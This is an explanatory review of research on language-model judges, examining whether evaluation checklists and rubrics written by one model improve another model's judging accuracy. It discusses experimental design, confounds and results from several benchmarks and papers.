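# Can evaluation criteria written by one AI model make another a better judge?

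## How does a model judge with written criteria, and how is an improvement measured?

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. People use these models to answer questions, write reports and carry out long tasks on a computer, and much of this work has no single correct form that a simple program could check. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model as a *judge*, which scores or compares the outputs of the *model under test*. Judges' verdicts are used to rank models and can serve as the reward in training, so a judge's mistakes can affect both the rankings and the models trained on its verdicts.

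Judges often work from written criteria. A *criterion* is one requirement that an output can meet or fail, and its *author* is the model or person that wrote it. A judge may use its *own criteria*, which it wrote itself, or *borrowed criteria*, which another model wrote or someone tuned for another model. Researchers use *expert criteria*, written by human annotators or specialists, as a reference.

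Using criteria written by another model can save money, because that model writes them once per task, while the judge grades every output of every model. *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of 1,000 test runs on WildBench, a collection of 1,024 real user requests. The cost was about $3,400 when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did all the grading, and about $71 when GPT-4o wrote the criteria once and the much smaller Llama-3-8B applied them. The saving is useful only if the small judge's verdicts are good, so we need to define what makes a verdict good.

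### Scoring one answer, comparing two

Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025), in *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, make the usual distinction between *pointwise* judging, in which the judge grades a single answer, and *pairwise* judging, in which it reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as models are added (ten models make 45 pairs for every prompt), and many judges favour an answer because of its position. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, countered this bias by running each comparison ten times, five in each order, and taking the majority verdict.

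A judge can also compare two answers using pointwise scores. Wei and colleagues graded each answer alone, preferred the one with the higher score, and called it a tie when the scores differed by less than 0.1. Mohammadkhani and Beigy object that separate grades miss fine differences that a side-by-side reading would show. The two procedures can disagree about the same pair, so an experiment has to use the same one throughout.

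In an invented example, a landlord asks a model to write a notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to noon. The notice must be under 40 words and name Ms Ortiz as the contact.

Answer A reads: "Dear tenants, we will switch off the water in the whole building for maintenance on Tuesday from 9 a.m. until noon. You may wish to fill a kettle or a jug beforehand. If you have any questions about this work, please call Ms Ortiz."

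Answer B reads: "Dear tenants, the water will be off on Thursday from 9 a.m. to noon. We are sorry for the inconvenience. Please call Ms Ortiz with questions."

An author who has seen only the landlord's request writes four yes/no questions and gives each a weight. The judge then answers each question for both notices.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the notice give the correct day and hours? | 60 | yes | no |
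| Does it name Ms Ortiz as the contact? | 20 | yes | yes |
| Is it under 40 words? | 10 | no | yes |
| Does it apologise for the inconvenience? | 10 | no | yes |

To choose between the notices, the judge needs an *aggregation rule*, which turns the verdicts on single criteria into one score or decision. Under "all must pass", an answer passes only if every reply is yes, so both notices fail and neither wins. Under "share passed", A gets 2/4 = 0.50 and B gets 3/4 = 0.75, so B wins. Under a weighted sum, A gets (60 + 20)/100 = 0.80 and B gets (20 + 10 + 10)/100 = 0.40, so A wins. The landlord would surely send A, since B announces the wrong day, but only the weighted sum picks A.

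In general, let *aᵢ* be 1 if the reply to criterion *i* is yes and 0 if it is no, let *wᵢ* be its weight and *n* the number of criteria. Then

share passed = Σ *aᵢ* / *n*  and  weighted score = Σ *wᵢaᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that brings ten published checklist methods under one interface, uses both formulas. It also offers a rule from Wei and colleagues that replaces the yes-or-no answer with the probability the judge assigns to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the judge assigns 55% to "yes" and 45% to "no", the question adds 0.55 to the total. This makes sense for small judges, whose answers can change from one run to the next. When Wei and colleagues asked Qwen2-1.5B the same checklist questions three times, its answers conflicted on more than half of them.

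The landlord never asked for the apology in the fourth criterion. The author may have added it because tenants expect one, or only because the author likes notices that apologise, and the wording doesn't show which. Much of the doubt about model-written criteria concerns criteria like this one.

### Checklists, rubrics and constitutions

The landlord's list is a *checklist*, a list of only yes/no questions. A *rubric*, a term from educational measurement, is any set of criteria, often with weights or several score levels. Every checklist is therefore a rubric, but a rubric that awards zero to five points for clarity is not a checklist. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) expect a rubric to have explicit criteria, written in natural language and divided into independent units that a grader can verify one at a time. A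 *constitution* is a set of general principles meant to apply to all prompts, such as a developer's published specification of how its model should behave.

Criteria can also be task-specific or general. *Task-specific criteria* are written for one prompt, so the question about Ms Ortiz is useless for the next request. *General criteria*, such as "is the answer accurate?", apply to many prompts, but the judge has to work out what accuracy means for each one. Wei and colleagues tested both kinds on answers that people had already compared. Llama-3-8B agreed with the human verdicts 55.6% of the time when it reasoned freely without a checklist, but only 46.9% with six fixed questions about qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and depth. With questions that GPT-4o had written for the particular prompt, it agreed 63.8% of the time. Two people agreed with each other 64.7% of the time, and guessing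 would give 33.3% because ties counted as a third outcome.

The information available to the writer of the criteria also matters. Chen and colleagues distinguish criteria based on the task's own requirements, criteria based on existing outputs (for instance, the contrast between a good answer and a bad one), and criteria based on outside knowledge such as professional standards. Reading the candidate answers lets the writer target the differences the judge must detect, instead of having to predict them from the prompt alone.

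### Where the practice comes from

People wrote the criteria at first. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels of harmful output with about ten principles in plain language, called a constitution. A model read two responses and picked the better one according to a principle. Its choices trained a second model, whose scores then steered the assistant's training. In 2024 and 2025, newer methods had models write the criteria as checklists. TICK, a method by Jonathan Cook and colleagues, prompted a model to write two to eight yes/no questions for each request. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) left less of the writing to the model. People chose the qualities to check and GPT-4o added to their questions, because checklists written entirely by models had mixed up qualities such as coherence and fluency. Average agreement among the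 12 judges rose by 0.45, and GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of summaries rose to 0.50, from 0.32 under an earlier rating method. Wei and colleagues then separated writing from judging completely, using GPT-4o to write the checklists and small models to apply them. With a checklist, their two-billion-parameter judge, Gemma-2-2B, ranked 12 models almost as human voters did. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.965, compared with 0.818 when it reasoned without a checklist. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones in these studies, but current methods still follow the same designs.

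### The grid of authors and judges

The question calls for an experiment that varies the model writing the criteria and the model judging with them separately. Every judge applies every writer's criteria to the same test items, and the results go in a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. Both must vary because, as *PReMISE* (2026) states, one judge with two different rubrics amounts to two different evaluators. Accuracy is therefore a property of the judge and rubric together.

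Take *N* pairs of answers for which people have already chosen the better one. Let *zᵢ* be the human choice for pair *i* and *ẑᵢ*(*j*,*R*) the choice of judge *j* with rubric *R*. Then

*A*(*j*,*R*) = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*ẑᵢ*(*j*,*R*) = *zᵢ*],

where the bracket counts 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise. This is *pairwise accuracy*, and guessing gives 50%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, use the same formula to compare judges that have no criteria, their own criteria or human ones. Two differences then measure what borrowed criteria contribute:

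gain over no criteria = *A*(*j*,*R*_author) − *A*(*j*,none)

gain over own criteria = *A*(*j*,*R*_author) − *A*(*j*,*R*_j)

The gain over no criteria helps a user decide whether to give the judge a borrowed rubric at all. If the user has already decided to use rubrics, the gain over own criteria helps them decide whether to use another author's. The first gain minus the second is *A*(*j*,*R*_j) − *A*(*j*,none), the effect of the judge's own criteria. If that effect is negative, borrowed criteria can improve on the judge's own and still leave it worse than with no criteria.

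The following accuracies are invented, in per cent, for three models that act both as authors and as judges.

| Criteria | Small as judge | Medium as judge | Large as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 | 78 |
| Written by Small | 55 | 66 | 74 |
| Written by Medium | 57 | 71 | 80 |
| Written by Large | 58 | 75 | 82 |

Small scores 58 when it judges with Large's criteria, which is 3 points higher than with its own criteria (55) but 2 points lower than with none (60). Reporting only the 3-point gain would suggest that Large's criteria help Small, when Small does best with no criteria. Large shows the reverse with Medium's criteria, scoring 2 points higher than with no criteria but 2 points lower than with its own. Medium's criteria therefore help Large, but less than its own do. Only Medium with Large's criteria gains on both comparisons (+5 and +4), which is the pattern to look for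 before concluding that one model's criteria make another a better judge.

Published experiments tend to vary either the judge or the model that writes the criteria, but not both. Furuhashi and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists by six methods and gave them to eight judges, including GPT-4o itself. On a set of 885 answer pairs, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist, but no single method of writing checklists was best for all judges. *EvoLM* (2026) describes a model that learned to write criteria with a single small judge and then wrote them for three judges not used in its training. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) instead varied the writer, using criteria from four models with GPT-4.1-mini always as the judge. The judge's accuracy on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, ranged from 64.0% with GPT-4.1's criteria to 86.2% with those of the best writer.

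The 22-point spread under one fixed judge shows that the choice of model to write the criteria can matter a great deal. It doesn't show whether GPT-4.1-mini would have done as well with its own criteria, or whether another judge would rank the four criteria-writing models in the same order. Results on one kind of task also may not hold for others. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Siro and colleagues had five models write rubrics and measured agreement across model families with the intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 means the raters are interchangeable and 0 means their scores have nothing in common. Agreement was 0.7–0.8 for dialogue but below 0.2 for summaries of biomedical text, a difference that an average over both tasks would hide.

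Small gains also need to be tested, because they could be due to chance. Since the two conditions use the same pairs, only the pairs on which the verdict changes affect the gain. If, out of *N* pairs, *b* turn from wrong to right and *c* from right to wrong, the gain is (*b* − *c*)/*N*. Suppose that 30 of 400 verdicts improve and 22 get worse. The gain is 2 percentage points, but 52 tosses of a fair coin would often split at least as unevenly as 30 to 22. Many of the differences in the invented grid would need several thousand pairs to be convincing.

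Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of pointwise pass/fail verdicts, because it depends on how many of the test items are flawed. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-written checklist that passed 5.6% of correct reports and rejected 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set with 90% flawed reports, but 52% on a balanced set. Reporting the pass rate for correct reports and the rejection rate for flawed ones separately avoids this problem.

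### What else can produce a gain

Borrowed criteria change several things about a judge's work at once, and the difference in accuracy includes them all.

The most common confounding factor is extra reasoning. A judge with a checklist answers several questions before it decides, whereas the baseline judge may have to give its verdict at once, as in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues. Furuhashi and colleagues used a fairer baseline, in which the judge first writes out its reasons. Wei and colleagues measured both baselines and found that, for some judges, the size of the improvement depends heavily on which one is used. Llama-3.2-3B agreed with people 26.6% of the time when it scored directly, 53.2% when it reasoned first and 58.6% with GPT-4o's task-specific checklist. The checklist therefore improved agreement by 32 points over direct scoring, but by only about five over reasoning first.

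Criteria can also contain the answer. One request in Wei and colleagues' paper is for the date of the fifteenth day after Christmas 2024, and one item on its checklist is whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025". An item for an engineering problem gives the correct stress, 375 MPa. The small judge can then look for a string instead of solving the problem. Wei and colleagues intend this and describe their checklists as a way to pass knowledge from strong models to weak ones. Such criteria help the judge as an answer key would, but this does not show that the model that wrote them knows what makes an answer good when no key exists.

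In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model judges grade the same answers to twelve open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, first with the full rubric, then with only the official answer, then with neither. Agreement among the judges, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. Without the official answer it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Removing the official answer left the score gap between stronger and weaker answers unchanged on a mathematics question the judges could solve themselves, but reduced it to about a third on questions that a grader can check only against the key. No human marker took part, so these figures measure agreement, not correctness, and the key came from the examining board rather than from a model. Still, the experiment shows that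 a benefit credited to a rubric can come almost entirely from the answer it contains.

Instructions to the author can guard against this. The prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) forbids criteria that answer the question directly or repeat one of the responses shown. A stricter design adds a condition in which the judge receives the author's answer but no criteria.

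Wei and colleagues tested a similar condition by giving small judges GPT-4o's written analysis of each response in place of their own. Qwen2-7B's agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts rose from 45.0% to 76.6%, but its agreement with a different strong judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only from 45.3% to 60.3%. Much of the apparent improvement came from repeating GPT-4o's opinion. Similarly, if the model that wrote the criteria also supplies the reference verdicts, a judge can score well by imitating that model. The grid therefore needs labels from humans or another independent source.

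Criteria can also come with learned weights. In one version of their method, Wei and colleagues fitted a statistical model to reference scores to learn how much each checklist item should count. In the engineering problem, one of the stress calculations received a weight of 0.296 and the cylinder's inner radius 0.069, whereas equal weights would have given each of the seven items 0.143. Learned weights made little difference for most judges, but for Llama-3.2-1B they raised the correlation between its ranking of models and that of human voters from −0.357 to 0.846. The judge and the questions were the same in both cases, so the wording of the criteria can't explain the gain. To keep weighting from distorting the comparison, every author in the grid should get equal weights or the same fitting procedure.

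The aggregation rule has to stay fixed for a similar reason. When Asgari and colleagues relaxed the rule from "all must pass" to "at most one No", without changing the judge's individual replies, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%.

The measured improvement also depends on how the test pairs are chosen. One way to find hard cases for a benchmark is to look for pairs that fool judges. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs with misleading surface features, such as those in which the answer people rejected was at least 1.5 times as long as the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini without criteria scored 40.2% on this set, almost ten points below chance. Anything that disrupts the judge's habits, including sensible criteria, raises accuracy on such a set, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to the gain on ordinary pairs. Testing on an unselected sample as well would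 show how much of the improvement remains.

### A control with irrelevant criteria

A judge may respond to merely having a checklist, as patients respond to being treated. To test for this placebo effect, researchers can give the judge criteria that the same model wrote for a different prompt, equal in number and format to the proper ones. The content of the proper criteria caused the gain if only they raise accuracy, but not if the irrelevant criteria raise it just as much.

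The form of a rubric's text may by itself affect a judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a simple predictor given only the rubric, not the response, can forecast a judge's verdicts better than chance on two benchmarks. This does not prove the judges wrong, since some criteria are hard to meet and a predictor can learn to recognise them. Comparing relevant with irrelevant criteria would help show how much of a gain depends on the match between criteria and task.

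The irrelevant-checklist control is informative only where the judge gives its own final verdict after working through the list, as in the experiments of Furuhashi and colleagues. A judge that applies the landlord's checklist to two poems will answer no to nearly every question, so the poems will tie under a mechanical rule such as the share of questions passed. Irrelevant questions may also distract a judge and push it below its normal level, which would make the proper criteria look better than they are. In Wei and colleagues' data, Mistral-7B agreed with people 58.8% of the time with task-specific criteria, 42.8% with the six general questions and 55.3% when it reasoned without a list. The task-specific criteria thus improved agreement by 16 percentage points over the general questions but by 3.5 over reasoning without a list, so an experiment that uses an irrelevant list also needs the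 reasoning baseline.

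## Do criteria written from the task alone help?

The easiest way to obtain criteria is to show a model the prompt and ask it to list what a good answer must do. The model sees no answers or human verdicts, so it can draw only on the prompt and its training. In most such experiments, the judge writes its own criteria, which shows whether writing them helps at all. A few experiments give one model's criteria to another.

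Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to measure how good such criteria are. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human verdict, and about 60% of the pairs concern general chat or coding. The team took the pairs from existing collections and kept those that passed at least one of three filters. The first selected demanding prompts, including those with unstated requirements (an explanation of blockchain for somebody's grandparents should avoid jargon). The second selected pairs in which the rejected answer makes the better first impression because it is much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. For the third, several judge models wrote assessments, and the team selected pairs whose assessments contained at least two kinds of reasoning error, such as an invented step or a forgotten instruction.

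Two annotators then independently wrote yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most prompts ended up with four to six criteria. The annotators had an advantage over a model that works from the prompt alone, because the team spot-checked the criteria for safety and reasoning tasks against other answers to make sure they still separated good answers from bad ones.

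Seven models then judged the pairs with no criteria, with their own criteria and with the expert criteria. The figures are pairwise accuracies in per cent.

| Judge | No criteria | Own criteria | Expert criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
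| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The judges were far better at using good criteria than at writing them. Writing their own criteria helped all seven judges, but five gained less than five points. Expert criteria added another 22 to 28 points, for both weak and strong judges.

The smallest gains may be due to chance. Gemini-3-Flash improved by 1.6 points, which is 18 pairs out of 1,147. If more than about 85 of its verdicts changed, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong, a net gain of 18 would not be unusual by chance. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from extra reasoning. Zhang and colleagues say the baseline judge gives its verdict without intermediate reasoning, but the prompt they print includes an instruction to compare the answers and explain the judgment before giving a verdict.

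Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Support Vector Rubrics*, a paper mainly about criteria learned from human preferences. GPT-OSS-120B scored 55.2% with no criteria, 59.0% with its own and 83.1% with the expert ones, close to the first measurement. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without criteria and 60.3% with its own. So the large gap between a judge's own criteria and expert criteria appeared again, but the small benefit of a judge's own criteria may disappear for the strongest judges.

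### How misleading pairs lower the baseline

As noted earlier, the choice of misleading pairs pushes some judges below chance and inflates the gain from any criteria that disrupt their habits. A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a judge follows a surface cue such as length on a share *s* of the pairs, that the cue points to the better answer with probability *h*, and that the judge is right with probability *q* on the remaining pairs. Then

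accuracy = *s* · *h* + (1 − *s*) · *q*.

With *s* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8, the judge's accuracy would be 70% on ordinary pairs if the longer answer is better 60% of the time (*h* = 0.6). On pairs chosen because the longer answer lost (*h* = 0), it would be 40%. Criteria whose only effect is to halve the judge's reliance on length, to *s* = 0.25, would raise accuracy by 5 points on the ordinary pairs, to 75%, and by 20 points on the selected pairs, to 60%.

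DeepSeek's results fit this account. Its 19-point gain from using its own criteria is the largest in the table, and most of it comes from chat, where accuracy rose from 26.5% to 61.3%. A judge that is wrong on almost three pairs in four has a misleading habit, and the criteria may simply have interrupted it. In science and mathematics, DeepSeek started at 56.0%, and its own criteria left it at 55.6%. Expert criteria raised it to 89.2%, which is much harder to explain as the interruption of a habit. The selection of pairs therefore casts more doubt on the benefit of a judge's own criteria than on the advantage of expert ones, though that advantage might also be smaller on ordinary pairs, where a judge has fewer mistakes to correct.

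### What the model-written criteria leave out

One user in RubricBench asked for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and wanted it "to handle all the cases". Handling every case is unrealistic, and the expert criteria require an answer to say so, define the subset it supports and implement that subset. The model-written criteria instead require full coverage, as well as a particular software library and a particular design pattern that the user never mentioned. A judge using the model-written criteria preferred an answer that presented a partial converter as complete over one that admitted the limits and gave working code for a subset.

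Another user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The expert criteria reward an answer that asks for the rate. The model-written criteria check the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that had assumed 3%. In both cases the model wrote criteria that took the premise of the request for granted.

This tendency does the most harm when a good answer is a refusal. DeepSeek judged 31.3% of the safety pairs correctly with its own criteria, 33.8% with no criteria, and 95.0% with expert criteria. But the expert criteria partly express a policy about what to refuse, and a criteria writer can't infer that policy from the prompt.

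To measure the problem across the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared the criteria that models wrote under five methods with the expert lists. *Recall*, the share of expert criteria that the model also wrote, ranged from 26.3% for TICK to 53.8% for CheckEval, in which people choose the qualities to check. The share of model-written criteria that matched no expert criterion ranged from 54.1% for RocketEval, which produced 4.4 criteria per prompt, to 76.2% for Auto-Rubric, which produced 13.2. Longer lists included more of the experts' criteria but also more that the experts had not written.

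Zhang and colleagues' term for the unmatched share, "hallucination rate", is too strong. Two criteria matched only if essentially the same answers would pass and fail both, so a sensible but broader criterion counted as unmatched. The model that did the matching also agreed with human annotators on only 79% of a sample. Another model rated how necessary each criterion was to the request, and it put 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the expert ones in the lowest class, for irrelevant or invented demands. Most unmatched criteria are therefore probably reasonable to check but don't decide which answer is better. The omission of half or more of the expert criteria looks like the more serious fault.

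Writing more criteria did not improve the scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, and two rounds of revision lowered its score from 46.7% to 45.7%. Gemini-3-Flash stayed near 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but it scored 75.4% with two expert criteria drawn at random from the full list and 85.3% with eight.

A small test with people supports the view that the criteria are at fault. Two annotators judged 100 of the pairs and picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with expert criteria, but only 61% of the time with criteria written by Gemini. Gemini as judge scored 83% and 54%, respectively, on the same pairs. If poor judging were the main problem, people should have done well with either list. But the annotators had to follow the list they were given, and the test had no condition in which they judged freely.

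### Mistakes with the right criteria

Even with expert criteria, the best judge in the table was wrong on almost 15% of the pairs. Zhang and colleagues examined what goes wrong. In one case, the prompt called for complete replacement code. The judge recorded that answer B did not provide it but still chose B for its better explanation. In another, the answer had to be in screenplay format and name a real professional quarterback. The judge marked both answers as failing the quarterback requirement, then counted the criteria each had met and chose the one that met four out of five. When two answers about drinking water both met every criterion, the judge added another criterion to separate them.

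These errors come from how the judge combines the criteria. It often reads each criterion correctly but isn't told which ones an answer must meet, or what to do when the list doesn't distinguish between the answers. Adding weights or a "must pass" label might remove some of these errors without changing the criteria themselves.

### When another model writes the criteria

RubricBench compares a judge's own criteria with those of experts, and only the small test with people uses criteria that a model wrote for someone else. The checklist experiment of Furuhashi and colleagues comes closer to the question, because GPT-4o wrote every checklist and the other seven judges used them. As described earlier, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. GPT-4o did worst with checklists it had revised after criticising its own first draft, and Qwen2.5-7B did worst with shortened ones. The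 small judges improved only slightly. Part of the test set consists of inputs designed to mislead judges, so the caution about RubricBench applies here too.

Furuhashi and colleagues also tested whether a judge needs a checklist every time. The judge first voted ten times without one, and they added the checklist only if enough votes went against the majority. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method. When the judges instead graded single answers from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any of the 48. That test had only 250 answers, and the human graders agreed rather weakly with each other, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

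Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time, with Qwen2.5-7B as judge. In the checklists that had lowered the judge's agreement with human verdicts, removing an item improved agreement for 42% of the items, though usually only slightly. The researchers read a sample of these harmful items and found more than 85% usable. Of the usable ones, 77% overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same tasks. They suspect that the human ratings are inconsistent. A model of this size may also answer a sensible question wrongly, or the question may be sound but have no bearing on which answer people preferred.

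A cleaner way to study borrowed criteria is to keep the same judge and change which model writes them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for images. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, picks the better of two images generated from the same description. Its accuracy is how often its pick matches the human choice in a benchmark called HPDv3.

| Author of the criteria | Accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
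|---|---|
| None | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 78.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2% |

If we take the results at face value, criteria from either of the other models help Gemini, but less than its own do. A user who can have Gemini write the criteria would then have no reason to use another model's.

These criteria, however, draw on human preferences as well as the task. The author saw about 100 pairs of images, each with the human preference, and explained why people had preferred that image. A second model call checked whether the explanation led to the recorded preference, and the author revised it up to five times if it didn't. A model then merged the surviving explanations into one rubric for the whole task. The printed example has ten general themes, including lighting, anatomy, legible text and signs of AI generation, and the judge uses the same rubric for every image description.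 So all three authors had access to human judgments, which may account for any gain.

The differences are also small compared with the variation between experiments. In the paper's main experiment, the same judge on the same benchmark scored 76.6% without criteria and 78.3% with its own, compared with 75.9% and 79.2% in the swap, so its gain was 1.7 points in one experiment and 3.3 in the other. Neighbouring authors in the swap differ by 0.8 and 0.9 points, about as much as the judge's scores shifted between experiments for unexplained reasons. In the main experiment, accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points over three runs, but each configuration uses one stored rubric, so that figure probably omits the variation from writing a new rubric each time. Criteria seem likely to help this judge a little, since they also improved accuracy for two other judges and on three other test sets, but the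 ranking of the three authors is much less certain.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* concludes from the swap that the gain comes from the rubric's structure rather than from biases shared by author and judge. It argues that even the weakest author, Qwen, closes more than half of the gap between no criteria and Gemini's own, but the actual share is slightly under half (1.6 of 3.3 points). More importantly, shared bias was never a strong alternative explanation, because a bias common to Qwen and Gemini would raise agreement with people only if people shared it too. The information in the labelled pairs is a stronger one, and the swap doesn't test it because every author still has that information. Testing the effect of structure would require the control with irrelevant criteria, which the paper lacks.

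Two other results in the paper bear on the claim. Gemini has a severe position bias: without criteria, it was right on 91.7% of pairs in their original order and 61.5% with the images exchanged. Criteria raised the first figure by 0.5 points and the second by 2.9, so most of the improvement came in the exchanged order, where the bias had lowered accuracy. This fits the idea that any explicit list makes the judge more consistent. But when the researchers added worked examples of human preferences from the benchmark's training data to the prompt for the model writing the criteria, Gemini's average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. The rubric's form was much the same but the information behind it was better, which suggests that information improves accuracy more than structure does.

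### Do models understand each other's criteria?

Borrowed criteria can help only if the judge reads them roughly as their author intended. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) studied this in *Learning to Judge* with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Qwen2.5-72B) wrote general criteria for dialogue replies, answers to instructions, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers, and then scored texts with those criteria.

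When the models saw only the task description, between 67% (Qwen) and 92% (Mixtral) of their distinct criteria corresponded to one in the human rubric. The comparable share in RubricBench is between 24% and 46%. These results are compatible because almost anyone who lists the qualities of a good summary will include coherence and relevance, whereas RubricBench requires criteria specific to each prompt. Giving the models examples of good and bad texts did not reliably bring their criteria closer to the human ones. The share rose from 73% to 94% for Llama and fell from 86% to 68% for GPT-4o.

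The agreement figures quoted earlier, 0.7–0.8 for dialogue and below 0.2 for biomedical summaries, come from the paper's transfer test, in which the other models scored texts using criteria written by GPT-4o and by Llama. The dialogue range fits Llama's criteria. The paper describes GPT-4o's criteria as equally transferable, but reports agreement for them ranging from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth, and only two of the seven figures exceed 0.7.

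Siro and colleagues infer that each model has its own "evaluation dialect" and understands its own criteria better than those written by people or other models. The evidence for this is weak. They measured how often a model gives the same score with and without example scores in its prompt. If models understood their own criteria best, their scores should change least often with those criteria, but in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, scores changed less often with the human criteria.

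The biomedical result also has a simpler explanation, which is that judges that can't tell whether a biomedical summary is accurate will disagree about its accuracy whoever wrote the criterion. When the five models used the human criteria for those summaries, their scores correlated with the human scores at between −0.09 and 0.30, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for dialogue. The experiment has no condition without criteria, and its transfer test measures agreement between models, so it doesn't show whether borrowed criteria made any judge more accurate. It does suggest that a written criterion can direct a judge's attention to a summary's terminology but doesn't supply the knowledge to check it.

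### Letting the author read sample answers

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* reports worse results for criteria written from the prompt alone and proposes a fix called *recursive rubric decomposition* (RRD). The paper uses two test sets. The first has 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers from JudgeBench. The second, PPE, has 10,200 pairs with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B each write criteria and judge with them.

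| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| From the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

On PPE, criteria written from the prompt alone lowered both judges' accuracy by 10 to 16 points, whereas on RubricBench such criteria had helped a little. The difference has at least two plausible causes. First, the PPE pairs come from ordinary use and nobody chose them to mislead judges, so the baseline is higher and a checklist has less bias to correct. Second, the RubricBench judge reads the criteria and then gives a final verdict, but on PPE a formula adds up the criteria each answer meets and the answer with the higher total wins. Answers that meet the same criteria therefore tie. If 30% of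 pairs tied and the judge were right on 61% of the others, accuracy would be 43% with ties counted as errors and 58% with ties counted as half correct. The rule for ties could by itself determine whether the criteria seem to hurt or help.

The reasoning behind RRD starts from a bound on the judge's error. Let each of *m* criteria vote for one of the two answers, with value +1 or −1. Let *μ* be the average vote in the direction of the better answer, *σ*² the variance of the noise in a vote, and *ρ* the correlation between the noise of any two criteria. If all criteria are equally good and have equal weight, then

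probability of a wrong verdict ≤ exp( −*mμ*² / (2*σ*²[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]) ).

The number of criteria, *m*, matters only through *m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*], which we can read as the equivalent number of independent criteria. Twenty criteria count as twenty independent ones if *ρ* = 0, but as only about three if *ρ* = 0.3, and at that value no list counts as more than 3.3. Additional sampled rubrics may have helped so little on RubricBench because they largely repeated one another. A criterion that tends to favour the worse answer has a negative *μ* and makes the judge less accurate.

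RRD tries to improve each of these quantities. The author reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the author splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet can't separate them. A filter then removes near-duplicates and any criterion that favours an answer by the small Llama3-8B over one by GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better. The procedure stops after 15 rejected proposals. By then the list has usually grown from about 7 criteria to 20. RRD then gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree with each other.

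RRD raised accuracy over no criteria in all four columns, by 4.0 to 17.7 points. The largest gain, GPT-4o's on JudgeBench, depends heavily on which models wrote the sample answers. When GPT-4o wrote all of them, accuracy was 62.3%, and the gain fell by 11 points. Most JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, and Gemini's samples may have shown the model writing the criteria how to reach it. Criteria that give the answer away are banned, but a criterion about a necessary step is allowed and can come close to giving it away. The researchers also report results from the stopping rule that worked best on these same 350 pairs. With equal weights, stopping after 20 rejections instead of 15 lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 66.3%.

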